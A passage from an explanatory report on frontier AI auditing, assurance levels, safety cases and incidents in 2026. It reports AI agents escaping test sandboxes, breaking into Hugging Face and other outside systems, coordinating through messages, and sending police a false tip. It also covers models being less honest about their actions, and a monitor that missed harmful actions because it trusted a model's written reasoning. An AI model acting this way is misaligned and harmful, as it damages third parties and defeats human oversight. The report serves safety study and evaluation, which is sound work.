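Deep access also creates security risks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March 2026, and that in May others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security. The team's small size is another limitation. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier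 laboratory, and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

### Four levels of assurance

Two evaluators can reach the same reassuring conclusion after very different amounts of checking. To show this difference, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit can give.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can detect |
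|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months. Several versions of a model through an ordinary interface, and a little internal information | Most of what the company states | Dangerous skills that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation |
| 2: Moderate | Months. Partial access to model internals, samples of test logs, safety cases, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of favourable results |
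| 3: High | Years. Full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; major training runs that the company did not disclose |
| 4: Very high | Continuous. Also hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Very little, mainly that nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

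Suppose the invented developer tests ten variants of its model on the hacking tasks and reports only the lowest score. An auditor at level 1 might get a higher score in its own tests, but would have to rely on the company to say which other tests the company had run. At level 2, the auditor could find the other nine results in the test logs if the sample included them. At level 3, it could monitor the tests as they happened. If the company had secretly trained another small variant and tampered with the monitoring to hide it, only a level 4 audit would be designed to find that variant.

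In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called level 1 the peak of current practice. Most outside assessments at the time used only public information and public products. A few recent ones had reached level 1, although some other industries would not count such limited work as an audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic resembles level 2 in its length and access, but it covered only one risk.

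A narrow audit can be right about what it examined and still give a false picture of the company. The auditor may have tested the best-known model while staff use a riskier one with wider permissions. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. Thieves may be able to reach the model through a poorly secured training system even if the public product is well protected. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover the whole company and each conclusion to lapse automatically when its main assumptions stop being true.

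Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible because the tools do not exist in usable form. At level 3, auditors would have to account for all of a company's significant computing so that it could not hide a large training run, which is technically hard to do reliably. They would also need continuous automated monitoring of models and deployments. Level 4 requires hardware that produces proof of what it has computed, records that nobody can alter unnoticed, and several mutually independent audit teams. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried software that lets a company and an evaluator work together without revealing their secrets to each other, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

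Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon. They estimated that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, though all these figures are very uncertain. Companies spend hundreds of millions developing a model, so money is probably a smaller obstacle than technology, secrecy and the supply of qualified auditors.

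### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

METR does not accept payment for its assessments, but it does accept free model access and tokens from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, as described in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Declining payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the goodwill of these companies, which can refuse access next time. For level 3 audits, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay. They also want evaluators to disclose financial ties, and staff to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs.

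The developer chose or agreed to the evaluator in all of the METR assessments described above. A developer could pick a lenient evaluator, or one with no expertise in the developer's weakest area. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) supports outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves companies a good deal of discretion. Brundage and colleagues would use standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst about what it could not see, as financial auditors sometimes do.

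Permission to publish has changed the most, as METR's own terms show.

| METR's work | Main evidence | Companies' power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, written answers, one staff interview | Review before publication |
| Anthropic's sabotage report, March 2026 | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Veto and redaction |
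| Four companies, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public information | Redaction and silent exit, but no approval of the public report |
| Part of Anthropic's risk report, 20 October 2026 | Internal version of the report | Veto and redaction |
| Acceleration at Anthropic, 5 November 2026 | Data on training and unreleased models, staff interviews | Redaction of anything non-public, which METR could disclose |

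In 2025, OpenAI let external evaluators publish freely about tests they ran independently on a released model, but they needed its approval to publish work done before release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Evaluators were therefore least free to speak when a warning could still have affected the decision to release the model.

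Relying on METR would remain a problem even if it had better terms. If its staff share a blind spot, no other outside group has seen enough of the same evidence to notice it.

### Whether companies act on the findings

An independent evaluator can be correct without prompting a company to change anything. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, looks for public evidence that companies responded to outside findings. It covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers identified 1,120 separate findings in these reports. Of those, 211 were adverse results about a named model or developer that could indicate a safety hazard as defined in the companies' own frameworks.

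Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. To count, a response had to be a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings in some documented way, but only one case led to binding action.

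Companies may have acted on some of these 86% of warnings. A company might fix a fault without announcing it, or fix it for several reasons and not credit the evaluator. The corrections Anthropic made to its sabotage reports after METR's comments would not count either, because they changed a document rather than a model or safeguard. The study's first author, Stephen Casper, has also argued for more outside scrutiny. He co-wrote the papers by Charnock and Brundage and signed the evaluators' open letter.

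A customer who reads about a serious fault in a model usually has no public way to find out whether the company has fixed it. Researchers who compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance recommend formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the problem and checking the fix. An evaluator could write these procedures into its contract before it starts testing.

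## Combining the evidence and deciding

After the tests and outside reviews, a developer has to decide whether to keep training a model, let staff use it or release it. Grading each piece of evidence is not enough to make that decision, because several reassuring results may depend on the same assumption. Engineers in other industries address this by writing a safety case, which joins all the evidence in a single argument that the system is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and revise it until the system goes out of service.

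### A template for hacking skills

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. In this inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. The developer starts with a broad claim and works down to claims specific enough to test. Some steps split a claim into parts, while others replace a claim about the real world with one about a test. Each step needs a side-claim that explains why the step is valid.

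| Claim | What also has to be true |
|---|---|
| The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Known and novel types of attack together cover every attack |
| It poses no unacceptable risk through known types of attack | The developer chose the right scenarios, including the easiest ones |
| It cannot make a technical non-expert as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding or exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure | The test tasks and pass marks are adequate |
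| It cannot get a non-expert above the pass mark on two sets of hacking puzzles | The test setups cover the ways such a person could use it |
| It scored below the mark in each setup | The testers brought out the model's full ability |

Most of the evidence enters at the bottom of the safety case, as test scores, transcripts and independent reviews of the testers' work. Developers can't test for types of attack that nobody has thought of, so for those the template relies on monitoring after release, a commitment to revise the safety case, and a procedure for taking the model offline quickly.

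Goemans and colleagues record doubts as "defeaters", which are reasons why the evidence may not support a claim. They suggest answers to some of them:

- Some attack methods are secret, so the developer may miss a scenario. It can work with national cybersecurity authorities.
- Testers may choose tasks that the model does badly. Outsiders can check the choice.
- A hostile state may have better training data than the testers and get more out of the model. The developer can set a stricter pass mark to allow for this.
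- A novel attack may do its damage before anyone notices, and the developer has commercial reasons not to withdraw a model. The template leaves both of these unanswered, though Goemans and colleagues say that a full safety case should address them.

Some side-claims have no supporting evidence. One example is the template's assumption that poor elicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons testers might fail to bring out a model's full ability.

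An inability argument also fails once a model is able to cause the harm. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and on 1 September it concluded that the model had. For such a model, the company would have to argue that its safeguards prevent the harm or that the model behaves well even when it could cause harm, and both are harder to show than a low test score.

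*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes a similar sketch and warns that a case built this way might be neither sufficient nor sound. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains part of the difficulty. Engineers usually argue that a system is safe under specified conditions and in its intended use. They also draw a boundary between the system and its environment, and drawing it too tightly leaves some risks unaddressed. A frontier model has millions of users with different aims, some of them hostile, so its developer can't limit the argument to intended use.

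A safety case can also be a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft type had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

### The weakest indispensable step

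The template's conclusion follows only if all the side-claims hold. Suppose the developer is 90% confident in each of the five side-claims in the table. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If they are not, the chance could be anywhere from 50% (when no two can be false together) to 90% (when they all hold or fail together). If confidence in one side-claim drops to 60%, the chance that all five hold can't exceed 60%, however strong the other four are. A developer therefore gains little by running more hacking puzzles when the main doubt is whether such puzzles predict real attacks.

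A doubtful step in an argument limits how far the argument supports its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true for other reasons. Anthropic's staff survey only weakly supported the company's claim about Opus 4.6, but METR accepted the claim because it had separate evidence. A second line of evidence helps most when it does not depend on the same doubtful step.

### Two clean tests with a common fault

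An invented example shows how much this matters. Before testing, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a dangerous capability. Each test misses the capability 10% of the time when it is present and never raises a false alarm. If one test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the capability falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

If the errors of two tests are independent, both miss the capability only 1% of the time, and two clean tests leave about a 0.25% chance that the model has it.

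Now suppose that 8 of the 10 percentage points in each test's miss rate come from one common fault. Both tests might use the same poor harness, for example, or the model might recognise both as tests. When the fault is present, both tests miss the capability. When it is absent, which is 92% of the time, each test misses independently at a rate of 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%. The chance that both miss is then

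0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022² ≈ 8.04%

Two clean tests now leave a chance of about 2.0%, barely lower than the 2.4% after one. Even a hundred clean tests with the same fault would leave it just under 2%. One more clean test without that fault would lower it to about 0.2%, if its errors are independent of the others.

The developer could estimate the common part of the miss rate by running both tests on models it knows have the capability, including some it has trained to conceal the capability. If both tests tend to miss the capability in the same models, they share a fault. In this example, treating the results as independent without such a check makes the developer about eight times too confident.

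### A grade, a probability or a verdict with doubts

The developer could report this result as a grade such as "very low", the form that Anthropic uses in its risk reports. A grade is easy to read, but both 0.25% and 2.0% might count as very low.

A probability lets readers weigh the harm of each possible mistake. If clearing a dangerous model is 99 times as harmful as holding back a harmless one, the developer should clear the model only when the chance of danger is below 1%. It would clear the model if it assumed the tests were independent, and hold it back if it allowed for the common fault. The probability also depends on the starting belief. A developer that started at 50% instead of 20% would end at about 7.4% instead of 2.0%.

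Goemans and colleagues state their overall threshold in words because they think that connecting test scores to a numerical risk threshold would imply more rigour than current methods can provide. They acknowledge that their template treats each claim as either true or false, and suggest that developers could assign each claim a probability and carry these probabilities up through the argument.

METR's reviews of Anthropic give a verdict with a list of doubts. The developer can use the list to decide what to fix, but a reader can't tell whether three "significant issues" leave a 1% or a 30% chance that the conclusion is wrong. The most useful statement would give a probability range along with the doubts. The hypothetical developer could say that the chance of the capability is roughly 2% to 7%, that the range reflects disagreement about how likely the capability was before testing, and that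 the main remaining doubt is about the harness that both tests used.

Such numbers are only as good as the judgement of the people who supply them. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Weather forecasters come close, helped by daily feedback. Experts on politics and economics did much worse in Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a study of 284 experts over about two decades. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time.

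Experts have also badly underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, gave it 2.3%. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025. One question can't show how well a group is calibrated, but when the forecast is about whether a model can cause harm, underestimating its capabilities is more dangerous than overestimating them. Nobody can score experts' probabilities of an AI catastrophe this way, because there are no outcomes to compare them with. But a developer can ask its experts to forecast results it can soon check, such as whether an outside team will get the model to score above the pass mark.

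### Classifying a model as a precaution

Developers often have to act before they can confidently estimate a probability. In such cases, OpenAI has repeatedly treated a model as over a threshold without having shown that it is. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented ones.

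| Date | Model | Classification | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on websites and a computer | High, biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model | High, cybersecurity | No definitive evidence that it reached the threshold, but OpenAI could not rule it out |
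| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Treated as possibly Critical, cybersecurity | Preliminary evidence. OpenAI could not rule it out |

By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though new models in general could reach the High risk level, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025).

The reasoning is that unnecessary safeguards usually do less harm than missing ones. For the two models at High, OpenAI added safeguards and still released the product. The burden was greater for Astra, because the Critical level also restricts development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the measures. The company required its strictest security for work involving Astra and monitored every use of the model with tools. Many training and testing jobs stayed on hold until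 staff had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run, partly because of the break-in at Hugging Face in July. It estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI applies the same principle on a smaller scale when its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

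A precautionary classification is a decision about how a company will treat a model, so readers shouldn't count it as a finding that the model has the capability. The company still needs separate evidence that its safeguards are good enough. It also has to rule out the next threshold up, which is Critical for a model treated as High.

Companies also differ in how they treat uncertainty. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as below its threshold for novel weapons despite "some uncertainty". Under OpenAI's rule, enough uncertainty would have put the model over the threshold. The two approaches are hard to compare because neither company has published a probability at which it considers a capability ruled out.

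OpenAI can hold back a model without applying a capability threshold. According to Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. This comparison was enough for the decision, but it would not have shown that the previous model was safe.

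### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. The developer whose model completed 24 of 100 attack moves had not shown whether the model was above or below the 30% mark. That model would go on sale if a regulator had to prove danger before acting, but not if the developer had to prove safety.

*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) argues that scientific understanding and systematic analysis should inform AI policy, which should in turn speed up the production of evidence. Its proposals include encouraging tests before release, requiring more disclosure from companies, monitoring harm after release and protecting outside researchers from legal threats.

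In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell criticise earlier calls for evidence-based policy. They warn that regulators who need strong evidence before they act will systematically neglect certain risks. They also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. They still consider evidence irreplaceable, and they want the first AI rules to help people identify and study risks. They list 15 goals for such rules.

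Both papers want governments to make companies produce and share evidence. They differ more over how much evidence a government needs before it does anything else. Supporters of a high standard can cite the danger of entrenching bad rules, and can also point out that critics can raise untested worries about any model. A supporter of Casper and colleagues can reply that developers hold most of the evidence, and that a company benefits from not looking for danger if regulators have to prove it.

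If the whole burden falls on the developer instead, a strict enough rule would block every model, including harmless ones, because a clean test can't prove that the rate of rare failures is zero. Barnett and Thiergart come close to accepting this. For high-risk systems, they would stop development unless reviewers judge that the assumptions behind the tests hold "with very high probability". Developers should still run tests whose assumptions they can't justify, but should not cite the results as evidence of safety.

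A burden of proof that depends on the possible harm avoids both extremes. Regulators could reasonably ask for proof of harm before restricting a model that might increase minor fraud, and ask for a safety case before the release of one that might help start a pandemic. They would still have to say how much doubt an acceptable safety case can leave.

### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed putting part of this burden on developers, including itself. InfoCom reports that one of the company's models exploited a configuration error and reached the internet during training on 20 September, and that the company suspended training work for the rest of the month. Eight days after the incident, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which states that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement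 learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical guidelines. Developers would check training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, track how often models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block a run. They would have models attack the training sandboxes to find gaps, store transcripts so that nobody can alter them, and use live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models by staff or customers.

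Mowshowitz also lists operational guidelines, some of which resemble parts of a safety case. Staff record dissents and look for defeaters through pre-mortems, in which they imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. The developer writes down the remaining risks, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve the run. Mowshowitz thinks implementing the full list would be a large improvement, but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He would give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well, and would count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it.

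His doubt is reasonable, because a list of safeguards becomes a safety case only when someone argues that together they are enough. It can be easier to change the system than to complete that argument. In October OpenAI decided to train its most advanced models without access to the live internet, using stored copies of web pages instead. OpenAI no longer has to show that a model in training would behave well online, only that it can't reach the live internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had questioned whether the safety benefit of this isolation would outweigh the drawbacks for a company that did it alone.

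In November OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. The company's internal advisory group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

OpenAI has also signed agreements with four outside organisations to examine claims that complement its safety cases. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo Research will spend four months on whether models could secretly work against the company, which Apollo calls subversion. They will assess four claims:

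- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The four claims are not independent. If a model could hide its reasoning, testers might misread a clean test result, and staff might overlook an attempt during internal use. The last claim therefore probably limits how much confidence the second and third can provide. Further tests that rely on reading the model's reasoning would have the same weakness.

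## Comparing test results with what happened later

Apollo can use records of what the models did to check one of its four claims, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Most conclusions from tests are too vague for later events to refute. A developer can fix this by writing down its predictions before release and later counting how many were right.

### Predictions that can be scored

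A prediction needs an event, a deadline, a probability, and someone other than the forecaster to decide whether the event happened. For example, "By 30 June, an outside team will get the model to complete more than 30% of single attack moves" is much easier to settle than "Somebody will misuse the model." The developer should also state which safeguards it assumes, because a warning may lead to better safeguards that prevent the predicted event.

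Suppose the invented developer makes three predictions for the six months after release, with made-up figures:

| Event | Predicted chance | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside team gets the model above the 30% mark | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Monitoring finds a customer trying to attack an industrial control system | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| The model reaches a computer outside its sandbox during a test | 5% | Yes | 0.90 |

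The squared error is the square of the difference between the predicted chance and the outcome, where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. Forecasters call the average squared error the Brier score, and a lower score is better. The developer scored 0.34. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, and the developer did worse almost entirely because of one confident mistake.

Three predictions are too few to judge a forecaster, since events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen. The developer would need dozens, probably collected over several models. The score is also nearly useless for catastrophes. In a year without one, forecasters who said 1% and 0.01% both get almost perfect scores. Sandbox escapes and bypassed safeguards, however, happen often enough to score.

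### Why proxy measures mislead

Doctors in the 1980s knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them, assuming this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that assumption. The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and randomised only those whose extra beats fell sharply, so every patient in the main comparison had already passed the proxy test. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

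The extra beats were a warning sign, and the drugs suppressed them. But the drugs could also cause fatal disturbances in heart rhythm, which doctors could not detect by counting extra beats. Training a model to do well on a safety test carries a similar risk, because the model may learn to behave well only in that kind of test.

In biology, proxy scores have so far suggested more danger than the best experiment found. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that outscore experts on biology benchmarks also help beginners in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and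 leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could not rule out a considerable effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The researchers had registered the main outcome in advance but chose the pooled analysis after seeing the results.

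People with models also got further through the work, even when they didn't finish, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Yet over the study they became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped. This is another reason to be careful with surveys of perceived usefulness.

The trial is evidence that benchmarks overestimated what novices could do with mid-2025 models. Much stronger models have come out since, and nobody appears to have published a similar trial with them.

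Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not rise correspondingly. The gap between coding and releases may exist because people still have to review the code, test it and decide what to release. A company that measured only coding activity could overstate the effect on finished software sixfold. Similarly, an AI developer that measures how much code its models write could overestimate how fast its research is moving.

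### What developers expected before summer 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "Very low but not negligible". OpenAI had no comparable rating, because none of its thresholds covers misbehaviour by the models themselves. The nearest equivalent was its precautionary High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity. METR had already judged small rogue deployments plausible in its May report on four companies.

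Readers can compare what each company had tested and expected with what its models did. But nobody can score a risk rating of "very low" against the incidents that followed, because the rating has no number or deadline and refers to catastrophes, and none of the incidents was catastrophic.

OpenAI's incident began during a test of how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The company had reduced the models' safeguards to see their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents got out of the test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. They were looking for ways to solve the test tasks. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

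OpenAI had foreseen that its models might be skilled attackers, which was one reason to isolate the tests. It had not expected separate agents to cooperate, or to use their skills on the systems around the test.

There had been signs of both. In May agents in training runs began leaving one another messages in a shared internal service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw part of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The shared service failed on 4 July after heavy use by agents. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the messages between agents meant.

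Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice warnings and to act on them. The public knows about the warnings in May and June mainly because OpenAI disclosed them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during hacking tests too. In an assessment dated 9 September, Anthropic describes four incidents in tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an internal research model and an early version of Opus 4.6. In the case Anthropic considers the most worrying, Mythos 5 put harmful software on 15 outside systems and got into a security company's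 database.

Anthropic had already seen milder behaviour of this kind. Its February report mentioned that Opus 4.6 had sometimes sent unauthorised emails to complete a task and had aggressively acquired login tokens, as NDTV reported at the time. But Anthropic writes that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never run a hacking test that contained signs of both a simulation and the real internet and had no solution within the permitted area.

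One test result was consistent with what happened later. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on tests of its behaviour, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found this version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks removing the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour. A difference small enough to be chance can still be real, and Anthropic could have run more tests before choosing.

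The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, the month before Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as very low. The evidence was in the company's own records, but nobody found it until August.

### How the incidents came to light

| Event in 2026 | When it happened | When the public learned of it | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 21 July | Hugging Face noticed an intrusion, and OpenAI later traced it to its agents |
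| First three Anthropic incidents to be disclosed | From April | 30 July | Anthropic searched its transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | January | 9 September | Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies | May | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal made an inquiry |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | October | Anthropic reviewed its test transcripts |

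KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* describes the Google case, and Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes the police tip. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar objected that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

Developers also watch how customers use their models. In a threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) describes cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to estimate how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each attack. These estimates are weaker than those from an uplift study, because nobody can observe the same attackers working without AI. The report also omits any misuse that Anthropic didn't notice.

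Monitoring can have large gaps. Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on contractors' conversations with its models between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A lack of blocked requests in those conversations is therefore no evidence that nobody made a dangerous request.

A monitor can also fail to flag a harmful action in a transcript because the model's written reasoning excuses it. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident to one of its monitors, a separate language model that reviews transcripts afterwards. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it relied on Mythos 5's written reasoning that everything was a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

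Public incident databases have a different weakness, because some of their entries are not events. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) is an entry in such a database about the publication of Anthropic's August risk report, with a summary written by AI. Anyone who checked Anthropic's ratings against the number of entries would count a change in the rating as an event. Researchers therefore need to decide in advance which kinds of entry count.

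### What an absence of reports is worth

A report can count as evidence about a model only after people have noticed the harm and traced it to the model. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion but did not know that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The Philadelphia police marked the false tip as spam. A public software library removed Mythos 5's harmful package within an hour, but Anthropic learned of the incident only when it searched its transcripts.

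Suppose, with made-up figures, that people would notice a certain harm 60% of the time and trace half of those cases to the model. The chance of a useful report is then 30%. If the harm has occurred, there is a 70% chance of hearing nothing. If it has not, and there are no false reports, silence is certain. So silence multiplies the odds that the harm has occurred by

0.7 / 1 = 0.7

If the chance was 10% beforehand, the odds were 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 0.7 gives 0.078, or a chance of about 7.2%. The chance would fall from 10% to 1% only if the harm produced a traceable report about 91% of the time.

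Adding another source of reports helps if it can catch problems the first one misses. If two independent sources each catch 30% of problems and neither reports one, the odds that a problem exists would be multiplied by 0.7², or 0.49. Two monitors that both rely on the model's reasoning being truthful would be little better than one.

A developer can estimate how reliably its search finds incidents by checking whether it finds the ones already known. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the January incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automated filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found all four known incidents and no others as serious.

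Finding all four cases is limited evidence that the search is reliable. Even if the cases were independent, a search that finds only 47% of such incidents would have a 5% chance of finding all four. At that rate, finding nothing more would reduce the odds of a further incident by only 47%. The four cases also came from the same partner's tests, so the search may be worse at finding other kinds of incidents. Anthropic could better estimate the share of incidents the search finds by planting a few dozen varied, invented ones in the transcripts.

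The September result was only that there were "no others as serious". In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also tried to get into federal, state and local government websites during tests. That does not contradict the September result if Anthropic considers these cases less serious, but a prediction that its models would take no unauthorised action on real websites would have been wrong.

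### How the assessments changed

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, Axios reported. Anthropic also said the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". If both ratings fit the evidence, outsiders can learn little from the change.

Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents more than its rating. On 30 July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. By 9 September it had concluded that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased, in that they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

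Anthropic had tested the first explanation by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still considers this a more severe form of known problems and thinks it is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack.

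A separate incident makes a configuration error seem a less important explanation. In July, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by UK AISI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the model had internet access by design. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that UK AISI found the model often continued even after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

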